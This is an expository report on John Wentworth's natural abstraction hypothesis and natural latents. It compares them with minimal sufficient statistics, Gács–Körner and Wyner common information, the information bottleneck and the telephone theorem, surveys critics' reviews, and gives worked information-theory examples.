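# Natural abstractions compared with sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck, renormalization and causal abstraction

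## The hypothesis and the information theory it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has small high-level summaries, and that a wide range of minds learn roughly the same ones. An abstraction is a description that throws away most of the detail of a system and keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world, such as "tree" for a certain arrangement of atoms, or "temperature" for the motion of the molecules in a room. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend), has done most of the work on the hypothesis. He came to it by asking what makes something an agent, such as a bacterium or a financial market. Fundamental physics has no boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so he took the boundary to be an abstraction itself and wanted to know what abstractions are.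 The question also matters for alignment, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields, so a machine that acts on human values needs concepts that correspond to the things people care about.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supplies the formal core of the hypothesis. Much of it will be familiar from statistics, information theory and statistical physics, which already had methods for finding small summaries that lose nothing relevant. Whether the theory restates those methods depends on which half of the hypothesis one means, the mathematics about probability distributions or the conjecture about minds.

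### Gears, gases and minds

One of Wentworth's standard examples is a gear in a gearbox. The gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number from it, the angle through which it has turned. Another example is a gas, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 post that announced his project, describes as balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. Everything else about the starting positions and velocities soon becomes useless for prediction, because the system is chaotic and even a tiny uncertainty grows until it outweighs the original information.

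In both cases, only a tiny fraction of the information in a full description of one part of the world matters far away from it, in space or in time. This is why his Topos Institute slides on the subject are titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*.

In the 2021 post Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three: abstractability (such summaries exist for most physical systems), human-compatibility (they are the concepts people use every day) and convergence (many kinds of mind learn them). He regards the first two as empirical. The third he sees as closer to mathematics, although he expects that it will take experiments to find out which theorems to prove. For a comparison with older work a different division is more useful, with the universality of abstractions on one side and their mathematical description on the other. Universality then splits into four claims:

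- **1a.** Most cognitive systems draw their abstractions from the same small pool. One mind may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal jiggling of one particular atom.
- **1b.** The pool is roughly discrete. Speed ω and temperature T are in it, and the endless blends ω^α·T^β, which shade into one another as α and β vary, are not.
- **1c.** Any sufficiently general mind can learn any abstraction in the pool. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples on first meeting it.
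- **1d.** Humans and machine-learning systems are both among the minds in question.

Claims 1a and 1b alone would allow people and machines to draw entirely different concepts from the pool, but 1c rules that out, at least in principle. Claim 1b lets a speaker convey a concept with a few examples. If concepts shaded into one another, a few examples would never settle which of many near-identical concepts the speaker meant.

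The phrase "most cognitive systems" has no agreed definition. In a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked Wentworth which agents he had in mind, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not explicitly address the question yet. The vagueness makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender can always say that two minds with different concepts are exceptions, which "most" allows.

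In the same interview he argued from how babies learn words. For an image of a million bits there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. So babies must already have a fairly short list of candidate concepts before anyone says "apple", and natural abstractions would explain what is on the list. This seems right, but it is weaker evidence for 1d, because people also share a brain architecture and an evolutionary history, and these could supply the list with little help from the structure of the world.

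The mathematical half, called the redundant information hypothesis, proposes that natural abstractions are functions of information that many separate parts of a system each carry. For example, a spinning gear's rotational speed can be calculated from any small patch by averaging the velocity of its atoms and allowing for the distance to the axle. The velocity of a single atom can't be calculated from a distant patch. The proposal has content only if most information in the world is like the single atom's velocity, in that distant parts of a system don't carry it. The reason to expect this is that physical influences are local, and noise and chaos wipe out detail as those influences spread.

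However, redundancy does not imply claim 1b, because any patch that yields both ω and T also yields every blend of the two, so the blends are as redundant as the originals. Either half of the hypothesis could also be true without the other. Minds might converge on the same abstractions for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as a common evolutionary past, or the world might be full of redundant information that different minds divide into different abstractions.

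### Entropy, mutual information and their relatives

The mathematics needs a handful of standard quantities. Suppose a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x). Its **entropy** is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions it takes to find out X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

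**Mutual information** is the number of bits that learning one variable saves on the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The second form makes it plain that X is as informative about Y as Y is about X.

Two variables X and Y are **conditionally independent** given a third, Z, when P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z)·P(Y|Z). Once you know Z, learning X tells you nothing more about Y. The readings of two thermometers in one room are a fair example. They rise and fall together, but if you know the true temperature, the error of one doesn't help you predict the error of the other. Conditional independence holds exactly when the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is zero.

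In a **Markov chain** X → Y → Z, X affects Z only through Y, so X and Z are independent given Y. In the children's game of telephone, for example, the third child hears the first child's message only through the second. Information about X cannot increase along the chain, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

Finally, the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P:

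D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. Mutual information is a special case, the extra bits needed when X and Y are encoded as if they were independent: I(X;Y) = D(P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)·P(Y)).

### Two pairs of variables

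Two small examples show these quantities at work, and shared information takes a different form in each.

In the **shared-bit pair**, X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2), where B, N1 and N2 are independent fair bits. In the **noisy-copy pair**, X1 is a fair bit, and X2 equals X1 with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1.

| Quantity, in bits | Shared-bit pair | Noisy-copy pair |
|---|---|---|
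| Entropy of X1 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy of X2 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint entropy of X1 and X2 | 3 | 1.47 |
| Entropy left in X2 after learning X1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.53 |

The numbers for the shared-bit pair come from counting bits. There are three in all, and one of them appears twice. For the noisy copy, someone who knows X1 is still unsure whether the flip happened, and that uncertainty is −0.1·log₂ 0.1 − 0.9·log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 ≈ 0.47 bits. Subtracting it from the 1 bit of entropy in X2 leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information.

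The variables in the first pair share a separate piece, the bit B, which can be extracted intact. The variables in the second pair only tend to agree, and no part of X1 appears intact in X2. The difference grows with distance. If we extend the first pair into a Markov chain X1, X2, X3 and so on, in which every variable holds B and a private bit, the mutual information between X1 and any later variable stays at 1 bit. If we instead extend the second pair by repeatedly making a noisy copy of the last copy, the information about the original falls from 0.53 bits after one copy to 0.32 after two and below 0.01 after ten. Likewise, information about a gear's rotational speed reaches the far side of the gearbox because nothing corrupts it on the way, while information about an atom's velocity is lost.

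### Latents, mediation and redundancy

Let X1 and X2 now be any two *observables*, variables that an agent can measure and predicts, such as the detailed states of two chunks of gas. A *latent variable*, or latent, is a variable Λ in the agent's model that the agent uses to explain the observables but does not observe. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a latent for a series of rolls. In *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, any conditional distribution for Λ given the observables defines a latent, so an agent has endless latents to choose from, and two conditions narrow the choice.

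The first is **mediation**. The observables must be independent once one knows the latent:

P(X1,X2|Λ) = P(X1|Λ)·P(X2|Λ).

Real systems meet this only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell allow for an error of ε bits:

D( P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(Λ)·P(X1|Λ)·P(X2|Λ) ) ≤ ε.

With two observables, the left-hand side is I(X1;X2|Λ), the information that X1 and X2 still share once the latent is known. A latent can easily mediate by containing a lot of information. For example, a complete record of every molecule in one of the two chunks mediates between them. More generally, X1 itself mediates, because no uncertainty about X1 remains once it is known.

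The second condition is **redundancy**. Each observable alone must be enough to work out the latent, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In the approximate version,

H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε.

If the observables are small patches from a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is a redundant latent, because you can tell it from any patch. Redundancy also has a trivial solution, a constant, which you can work out from any observable.

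An entropy and a KL divergence may look like different yardsticks, but the first is a case of the second. Suppose that someone who knows X draws a value of Λ and then, independently, draws another. If X determines Λ the two draws always agree. The KL divergence between the true state of affairs, in which the second value is an exact copy of the first, and the two independent draws is

Σ P(x,λ) log₂ [ P(x,λ) / (P(x)·P(λ|x)·P(λ|x)) ] = −Σ P(x,λ) log₂ P(λ|x) = H(Λ|X).

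Both conditions therefore carry errors in the same currency, and Wentworth and Lorell can add them up in the course of a proof.

A **natural latent** is a latent that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions, exactly or to within a stated ε. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains that a mediator contains essentially all of the information that the observables share, while a redundant latent contains essentially no other information. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules yields nearly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It is also a mediator, because chaos makes the microscopic states of well-separated chunks nearly independent given the temperature.

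Wentworth and Lorell observe that an exact natural latent exists if and only if some equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) holds with certainty and the observables are independent given the common value. The shared-bit pair meets this condition because both functions can return B, and the private bits that remain are independent. The noisy-copy pair has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur, so f1(0) and f1(1) must each equal both f2(0) and f2(1). Both functions are therefore constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves all 0.53 bits of mutual information between X1 and X2.

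Here is how a few candidates fare, taking the worse of the two redundancy errors in each case.

| Candidate latent | Mediation error, in bits | Redundancy error, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-bit pair: a constant | 1 | 0 |
| Shared-bit pair: X1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared-bit pair: B | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-copy pair: a constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| Noisy-copy pair: X1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Noisy-copy pair: a hidden bit | 0 | 0.30 |

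The hidden bit in the last row is a fair bit C, and X1 and X2 are copies of C, each flipped independently with probability of about 0.053. They disagree when exactly one copy is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 ≈ 0.1, as in the original set-up. X1 and X2 are independent given C, and either one alone leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about C. The noisy-copy pair therefore has no natural latent if we require zero error, but it has one if we allow an error of a third of a bit, which is large for variables that hold only one bit each.

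Larger systems do better. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch alone makes it almost certain whether heads or tails was in the majority in the first. The remaining entropy is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The majority result is therefore approximately a redundant latent. It is a poor mediator, because 900 heads in one batch suggests about 900 in the next, and knowing only which side was in the majority does not. The coin's bias is an exact mediator.

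Redundancy has had more than one definition. An earlier, weaker version required only that the latent be recoverable after leaving out any single observable. With three observables, a bit that appears in X1 and X2 but not in X3 meets this requirement, though X3 gives no information about it. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* uses a stronger version, in which any one observable gives approximately the same information about the latent as all of them together. This version still allows the latent to include unrelated noise. In the shared-bit pair, a latent made up of B and the result of an unrelated coin toss passes, because X1 and X2 together are no better than X1 alone at guessing the toss. The entropy condition excludes this latent, giving it an error of 1 bit. In this report, "redundancy" without qualification means the entropy condition.

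All the versions assume that the world has been divided into observables. If the three bits of the shared-bit pair are divided so that B is one observable and the two private bits together are the other, the observables are independent, so a constant is a natural latent and B has no special standing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents in their theorems agree on the division. They usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, though the proofs do not require it.

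### What would count as a restatement

The claim that natural latents restate older work could mean that the definition is the same. Two definitions are the same if, for every distribution over the observables, they pick out latents that determine each other, so relabelling a latent's values makes no difference. A single distribution for which the latents don't determine each other refutes this claim, and the two pairs above provide a quick test. Measures of shared information that agree on 1 bit for the shared-bit pair can give quite different values for the noisy copy, depending on how they treat shared information that can't be isolated as a separate part.

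The complaint could also be about a theorem, in which case one has to compare its assumptions and conclusions with those of the older result. If they differ only in notation, the complaint is right. More often the older result covers only part of the newer one. For instance, it might hold only in the exact case, whereas Wentworth and Lorell prove their theorems with error terms, which they need because exact natural latents are rare outside toy examples.

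In a looser sense, the work is new because it applies an old idea to a new question. A statistician who compresses a data set usually wants to estimate some parameter from the summary. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, and they prove that natural latents are what guarantees it. Every part of that proof could have a precedent even if no one had used the parts for this purpose before. People who agree about all the mathematics can still disagree about how much credit the new use deserves, which is partly a matter of taste.

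That theorem represents an agent only as a probability model over the observables. Whether claims 1a to 1d are true depends on what a brain or a trained network learns, specifically whether it contains such a model and whether it settles on the natural latent out of the endless possible latents.

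## What critics and authors have said about earlier work

Critics have accused Wentworth of overselling his results, being imprecise and paying too little attention to other people's work. Published claims that his theorems are old theorems under new names are much harder to find. Most of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, the online forum where he publishes, and people there who know the older literature tend to present it as a connection worth exploring.

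This record is good evidence about who knew what, who gave credit and how strongly people felt, but poor evidence about whether two theorems are the same. Authors can fail to cite a result that they have substantially extended, and commenters can fail to notice that a theorem is fifty years old.

### The 2023 reviews

Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed the whole research programme in 2023. They discussed it with Wentworth, showed him a draft and wrote out complete proofs of two of his theorems. Their review has the fullest list of precedents, covering machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and the philosophical debate about natural kinds (categories that exist in nature and not just by human convention). The entries closest to the programme's mathematics are the information bottleneck and Gibbs sampling.

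The information bottleneck compresses a variable X into a summary T that keeps the information X carries about a chosen target Y. Lang, Chan and Jenner call a deterministic version, which minimizes the entropy of T, "quite similar in motivation" to finding abstractions as redundant information. They are comparing the purposes of the two methods and don't try to derive either one from the other.

The remark about Gibbs sampling goes further, because it concerns the procedure itself. Wentworth had defined redundant information by drawing values for all the variables, then repeatedly picking one at random and redrawing it given the current values of the others. Any information the final values still carry about the original ones must have been stored in more than one variable. In the shared-bit pair, redrawing X1 scrambles its private bit but restores B, because X2 still holds it, so 1 bit survives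 any number of redraws. In the noisy-copy pair, every redraw has a 10% chance of changing the copied bit, and eventually no information about the original bit survives.

Wentworth's resampling is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution, except that a Gibbs sampler usually resamples the variables in a fixed order. A statistician wants the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point, while Wentworth wants to know what information about the starting point is never lost. He had already noted in his own post that resampling belongs to this family of methods.

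Wentworth also knew about partial information decomposition, which splits the information two variables give about a third into shared and unshared parts. Researchers in that field listed properties that a measure of shared information should have, then proved that no measure can have them all. Wentworth told the reviewers that the approach was no use to him because it deals with small systems, where he did not expect a good definition of redundancy to exist. His later theorems with Lorell apply to as few as two observables, but they concern information the observables share with each other, not the information they give about a separate target.

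Lang, Chan and Jenner's complaint about earlier work is that Wentworth engages with it too little. They think many people have had similar ideas, most notably the researchers who study whether different neural networks learn the same internal features. More engagement would let Wentworth use their evidence and help readers who know those fields see which parts of his work are new and which are familiar ideas in a different framing. This is a serious criticism of how he presents his work, but the reviewers don't name a theorem of his that somebody else had already proved, and they credit him with significant conceptual progress.

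Wentworth replied to the review heading by heading. He agreed with several criticisms, including that the theorems dealt with infinite limits when real abstractions are finite, and he defended his reliance on a particular choice of variables. His reply ends with the heading on experiments, so he did not answer the complaint about earlier work there, which comes next in the review.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a harsher review in the same year, after questioning Wentworth at length in person and online. He credits Wentworth with good intuitions and with trying to solve the whole problem, and says he pursued the same idea himself some years earlier. But he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

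Soares mainly objects to the gap between Wentworth's English and his mathematics. For example, Wentworth had written that his telephone theorem, which concerns the information that survives a long chain of intermediaries, shows that the summaries people use are estimates of deterministic constraints in the systems around us. Soares expected to trace that claim back to the theorem but could not. Another theorem he examined held only for infinitely many variables, but he wanted to apply it to windows, and there are only finitely many windows.

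Soares also objected to Wentworth's generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Under the original theorem, roughly, if a summary of fixed size can replace the data however many independent measurements one takes, the measurements must follow one of a special class of distributions, which includes the normal distribution. Wentworth extended this to networks of variables that influence one another. Soares accepted the theorem but thought it assumed that small summaries exist and left out the interesting part, which is why the world so often allows them. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and said he had not been paying enough attention to it.

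These remarks do not amount to a claim that the work repeats older results. Soares comes closest when he says that he already knew how to find abstractions such as energy in very well-behaved cases and had hoped for a theorem that applied more widely. But he also says that, for the simple case of a gas, he had not seen theorems written from exactly this point of view, although he thought they would be easy enough to prove.

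His verdict also has less support than its tone implies. The one refutation he works through in detail is of Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. He says he has nothing as short or crisp against natural abstractions, and that he gave up on fully digesting the mathematics. Still, he is an able reader who put in many hours, so his judgement is worth something, particularly on whether the work is oversold.

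People who talked with Wentworth disagree about whether he oversold his results. One commenter, who asked him about his progress every month or two, said that Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative, and did not feel misled. Soares answered that Wentworth had given him the same caveats and had oversold the results anyway. Wentworth said that he and Soares had talked when he was most optimistic about the mathematics, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be, though he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Both reviews predate the 2025 paper, whose theorems hold for finitely many observables with stated errors, so that part of Soares's complaint does not apply to natural latents as Wentworth and Lorell now define them.

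### Readers who point to older results

Commenters have pointed out individual precedents. A physicist who had studied under Wojciech Zurek commented on the review by Lang, Chan and Jenner that the emphasis on redundancy resembled quantum Darwinism, Zurek's theory of why the quantum world looks classical. In this theory, some properties of an object become objective because many separate parts of its surroundings carry a record of them, so different observers can each get the same answer. The commenter acknowledged that the connection might be too tenuous.

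He also noted that physicists value quantities such as temperature and pressure largely because one can predict their future values from their present ones without knowing anything about the molecules, and said he had not found this idea in Wentworth's posts. One of the reviewers replied that, as far as he understood, Wentworth was deliberately not defining abstractions by predictability.

A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an October 2024 post, pointed to "pretty large literatures" that seemed at least somewhat relevant, on causal models, identifiability (when data are enough to determine a model's hidden variables) and contrastive learning (in which a network learns similar representations for two views of the same thing). The commenter was suggesting reading and did not name a result that natural latents duplicate.

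In their notes, another reader groups together all settings of the observables that give the same prediction of each observable from the others. The reader observes that these groups form a natural latent under the weaker definition of redundancy, which leaves out one observable at a time. The reader also says that natural latents generalize the causal states of James Crutchfield, a physicist who uses a similar grouping to find the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its whole past does. If that is right, causal states are a close precursor to natural latents, but Wentworth's work goes beyond them.

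*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a LessWrong post that cites the 2025 paper, makes the most explicit link to older theory. Its two answers are the measures of common information that Peter Gács and János Körner published in 1973 and Aaron Wyner in 1975. The post equates the requirement of zero mediation error with the constraint in Wyner's definition, and links redundancy to Gács and Körner's definition. An exact natural latent then exists only when the two measures are equal.

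This post is the closest thing to a case that natural latents restate older theory, though its author doesn't accuse anyone of that. It uses the older theory to explain why natural latents have to be approximate, and it begins a series that builds on them. A commenter welcomed the connection and pointed to a related method, correlation explanation, which Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced in 2014. It searches for latents that leave as little dependence as possible among the observables, which is also the aim of the mediation condition.

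Readers have received the authors' own posts warmly. One reviewer wrote that *Natural latents the math* deserves to be remembered as a classic of the forum. Commenters on the forum version of the 2025 paper corrected a diagram, asked which properties of the KL divergence the proofs need, and suggested a treatment in category theory, but none said that the paper repeated a known result.

One reader re-proved the first theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which says that a mediator determines every redundant latent. The proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses the ordinary algebra of information theory, whereas Wentworth and Lorell manipulate diagrams of which variable depends on which. The reader calls the new proof more succinct and the original better suited to working directly with causal structures. The new proof suggests that an information theorist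 could have proved the theorem long ago with standard tools, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

### What the authors cite

The 2025 paper has five references. It cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine on the problem that theories with quite different contents can make identical predictions, and Judea Pearl's book on causality for the diagrams. The other three are a paper on extracting interpretable features from language models, a company's blog post on merging trained models, and a paper arguing that different neural networks converge on similar representations. It cites nothing on sufficient statistics, common information or the information bottleneck.

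Wentworth and Lorell expect readers to know mediation already but say that redundancy is probably less familiar, especially in their definition. A newcomer would not learn from their paper that these two conditions have a history. Gács and Körner had described, 52 years earlier, the exact case of redundancy, in which either observable alone determines the latent.

Wentworth knows the older mathematics and tends to name his sources in conversation. In his 2022 AXRP interview, he named the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, explained that it was about sufficient statistics (summaries that keep everything relevant in the data), and said he had generalized it because the original covers only repeated independent measurements. He pointed out that statistical mechanics already uses the kind of distribution that the theorem identifies. He also said that two other alignment researchers, Scott Garrabrant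 and Paul Christiano, were working on basically the same problem, having come to it from very different directions. He did not mention common information or the information bottleneck when explaining abstraction in that interview.

Wentworth and Lorell say that people lack mathematical foundations for guaranteeing that two agents' concepts will match, and they present the natural latent conditions as a first step. They don't claim to have invented conditional independence or shared information, so the thin reference list is more a failure of scholarship than a false claim of priority. Still, their statement that the conditions offer "any mathematical foothold at all" on such questions would be easier to assess if they had discussed the nearest alternatives.

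### Formality and academic incentives

Wentworth replied to Lang, Chan and Jenner's complaint about precision with a general defence of his way of working. He argued that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality. In his view, academics have an incentive to make their work defensible, so they add whatever assumptions will turn a sketch into a full proof, even if those assumptions match reality badly. They also prefer an experiment that is hard to criticise to one that would teach them more. He granted that defensibility has some value even to someone who only wants the truth, but he was trying to find the right pieces quickly and would worry about defensible proofs once he had them. In the AXRP interview he said more bluntly that academia mostly steers people in the field towards whatever is easier to publish.

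One of the reviewers agreed about academia, saying he had put things into his own papers purely to make them defensible, but he thought more precision would get Wentworth to useful true results faster. Two failed proofs partly support the reviewer's view. Before the review came out, Wentworth told the reviewers that his proof of a hoped-for link between abstractions and the special distributions in the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem was wrong, and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. When he and Lorell posted the 2025 paper, they announced a proof that whenever a natural latent with some randomness exists, so does one that is a deterministic function of the observables. They later found a fatal flaw and marked the claim as withdrawn in the post. Wentworth could fairly answer that he found these errors and reported them, as people who work quickly are supposed to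 do.

The defence works better for proof sketches than for missing citations. A premature formalization can send research in the wrong direction, but a reference to Wyner probably couldn't, and it might have saved time. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, the sequel to the post on common information, examines how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be at the same time. For two jointly normal variables, the answer follows from a relaxed version of Wyner's problem that Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had already solved in work published by 2021. A short identity linking the two errors was enough to carry their solution over to natural latents.

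## Comparison with minimal sufficient statistics

Ronald Fisher defined sufficiency in the 1920s, giving statisticians a theory of summaries that lose nothing relevant. Wentworth built his early theorems on it. For two observables with no error allowed, a natural latent is a special kind of sufficient statistic, and the proof takes only a few lines. The approximate version doesn't match sufficiency as closely.

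### Sufficiency and minimality

Suppose the distribution of some data X depends on an unknown parameter θ. A statistic is any function of the data. Fisher called a statistic T **sufficient** for θ if the distribution of the data given T is the same for every value of θ. For example, if 612 of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias came up heads, every order of those heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the bias. The order therefore adds no information about the bias, and the number of heads is sufficient.

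The full record of the flips is also sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't require compression. In 1950 Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé defined a **minimal sufficient statistic** as a sufficient statistic that is a function of every other one. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) describes it as the coarsest grouping of the possible data that loses no information about the target. The paper also defines sufficiency and minimality using mutual information, which requires a probability distribution over θ. T is sufficient exactly when I(T;θ) = I(X;θ), and it is minimal if it also has the smallest I(X;T) of any sufficient statistic.

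Natural latents involve no parameter, only observables, but the definition carries over. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call a function T of X sufficient for another random variable Y when X and Y are independent given T. The minimal one then has a simple form. It is the prediction

m(x) = P(Y | X = x),

the whole distribution over Y that someone should hold after seeing x. If T is any sufficient statistic, this prediction depends on x only through T, so it is a function of T. The prediction is also sufficient, because values of x that lead to the same prediction are interchangeable for anyone who cares only about Y. Any two minimal sufficient statistics are functions of each other, so the minimal sufficient statistic is unique up to relabelling.

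In the shared-bit pair, someone who sees X1 = (b, n) should predict that X2 is (b, 0) or (b, 1) with equal probability. The prediction depends on b and not on n, so the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is the shared bit B. By symmetry, B is also the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1.

In the noisy-copy pair, X2 = 1 has probability 0.1 given X1 = 0 and 0.9 given X1 = 1. Since these probabilities differ, X1 can't be compressed without losing information about X2, so the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2 is X1 itself. Likewise, the minimal sufficient statistic of X2 for X1 is X2. The two statistics disagree one time in ten, and each keeps a full bit even though X1 and X2 share only 0.53 bits of information. The information bottleneck was designed to relax the requirement that a statistic keep all the shared information.

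### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* applies minimal sufficient statistics to the physical world. He models the world as a game of telephone, a Markov chain X0 → X1 → X2 → … in which X0 might be the state of a toaster and each later variable the state of a layer of air further out. Each layer must be a Markov blanket, a boundary that every influence from the inside has to cross to reach the outside. The layers can also be successive moments in time, such as snapshots of a gas in a box.

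The abstraction at layer t is f_t(X_t) = P(X0 | X_t), the best prediction of the original message from that layer alone. It is the minimal sufficient statistic of X_t for X0. The theorem has two parts:

- f_t(X_t) keeps all the information that X_t has about X0.
- As t grows, f_t(X_t) and f_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) become equal. More precisely, the chance that they differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

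The first part is the property of predictions derived above. For the second, note that information about X0 can't increase along the chain or fall below zero. It must therefore approach some limit (provided that it was finite to start with), and the losses from one layer to the next must shrink towards zero. Because the variables form a Markov chain, each loss is

I(X0;X_t) − I(X0;X_{t+1}) = I(X0;X_t | X_{t+1}),

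the information that X_t would still add about X0 for someone who already knows X_{t+1}. This in turn is the average of D( P(X0|X_t) ‖ P(X0|X_{t+1}) ), the KL divergence between the predictions at the two layers. When it is zero the predictions agree in every case that can occur, and when it is small they are usually close.

The two pairs have different limits as chains. In the shared-bit chain, every layer determines B and gives no information about the private bit, so the prediction is the same at every layer and the limit is B. In the noisy-copy chain, the probability that X0 = 1 is 0.9 or 0.1 after one copy, 0.82 or 0.18 after two, and about 0.55 or 0.45 after ten. It tends to one half whatever the message was, so the abstraction is a constant.

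Wentworth reads the second part as a claim about constraints. In the long run, information survives only if some quantity calculated from one layer equals a quantity calculated from the next, just as an isolated gas has the same energy from one moment to the next. He admits an exception, which he illustrates with string. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of a first piece, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. No length passes exactly from one generation to the next. But the average length in a late generation still estimates the original as well as a single measurement with an error of standard deviation σ, because each generation has twice as many pieces as the last and so adds less error to the average. The averages of successive generations get closer and closer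 without becoming equal.

In the appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner warn that summaries of the theorem tend to omit that the surviving quantities may only become equal between parts of the system in the limit. Wentworth's own project update had described them as exactly equal, without mentioning the limit.

Both parts of the telephone theorem follow from older results. Lehmann and Scheffé's theory covers the first, and the second is a special case of a convergence theorem that Joseph Doob had proved by the 1950s. In a Markov chain, the prediction from layer t+1 is the expected value of the prediction from layer t, given layer t+1. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a reversed martingale, and Doob showed that reversed martingales converge. His result is slightly stronger than the telephone theorem, because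 it shows that the predictions themselves converge with probability one, not only that neighbouring predictions grow close.

Commenting on the post, Lang similarly called the mathematics "pretty tautological", although he found the proof non-trivial and thought that tautologies can have interesting structure. In his reading, the theorem combines two facts: one needs to keep only the conditional distribution, and information cannot be lost indefinitely. He also wrote out the finite case in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, where two layers carry equal information about the message if and only if their values give the same predictions whenever those values can occur together.

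Wentworth added the choice of chain. He takes nested boundaries in a causal model of the physical world and identifies the information that persists as one moves outwards with the concepts people use. The theorem applies only if the boundaries are complete. For example, information can seem to vanish and return when someone forgets a fact and looks it up in a book a year later, so the layer for that year must include the book.

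Lang also objected to the direction of the theorem, which describes what increasingly distant layers X_t reveal about a fixed message X0. An abstraction of a gear is supposed to summarize the gear well enough to predict many distant things. That summary would be the minimal sufficient statistic of X0 for X_t, but the theorem uses the minimal sufficient statistic of X_t for X0. These are different variables in the noisy-copy pair.

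### A natural latent is minimal and sufficient in both directions

Unlike a minimal sufficient statistic, a natural latent is defined symmetrically in X1 and X2. Let M1 be the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 for X2, and M2 that of X2 for X1. An exact natural latent exists if and only if M1 and M2 determine each other, in which case it is equivalent to both.

To see why, suppose that Λ is an exact natural latent, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty and X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Since Λ is a function of X1, adding it to X1 changes no prediction. Mediation then makes X1 itself unnecessary:

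P(X2 | X1) = P(X2 | X1, Λ) = P(X2 | Λ).

So Λ is a sufficient statistic of X1 for X2, and M1, being minimal, is a function of Λ. Λ is also a function of M1. Because Λ = f2(X2), the prediction P(X2 | X1) gives positive probability only to values of X2 with the right value of Λ, so the prediction determines Λ. Therefore M1 and Λ determine each other. The same argument with X1 and X2 exchanged shows that M2 and Λ do too.

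For the converse, suppose M1 and M2 determine each other, and take Λ = M1. Λ is a function of X1 by definition and a function of X2 through M2, which gives redundancy. Λ also mediates, because sufficiency means that X1 and X2 are independent given M1.

One step of this proof is a case of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Here M1 is the mediator and Λ is the redundant variable. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the intuition by comparing the mediator to a pipe that is the only way for information to get from one side to the other.

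The result extends to any number of observables if one uses each observable's minimal sufficient statistic for all the others together. An exact natural latent exists when all these statistics are the same variable up to relabelling.

The exact definition therefore adds no new object to statistics. It picks out the distributions for which the minimal sufficient statistics coincide. The shared-bit pair meets this condition because both statistics are B. The noisy-copy pair does not, because X1 and X2 are not functions of each other. Lehmann and Scheffé's statistic exists for every pair of discrete variables, whereas an exact natural latent exists only in special cases.

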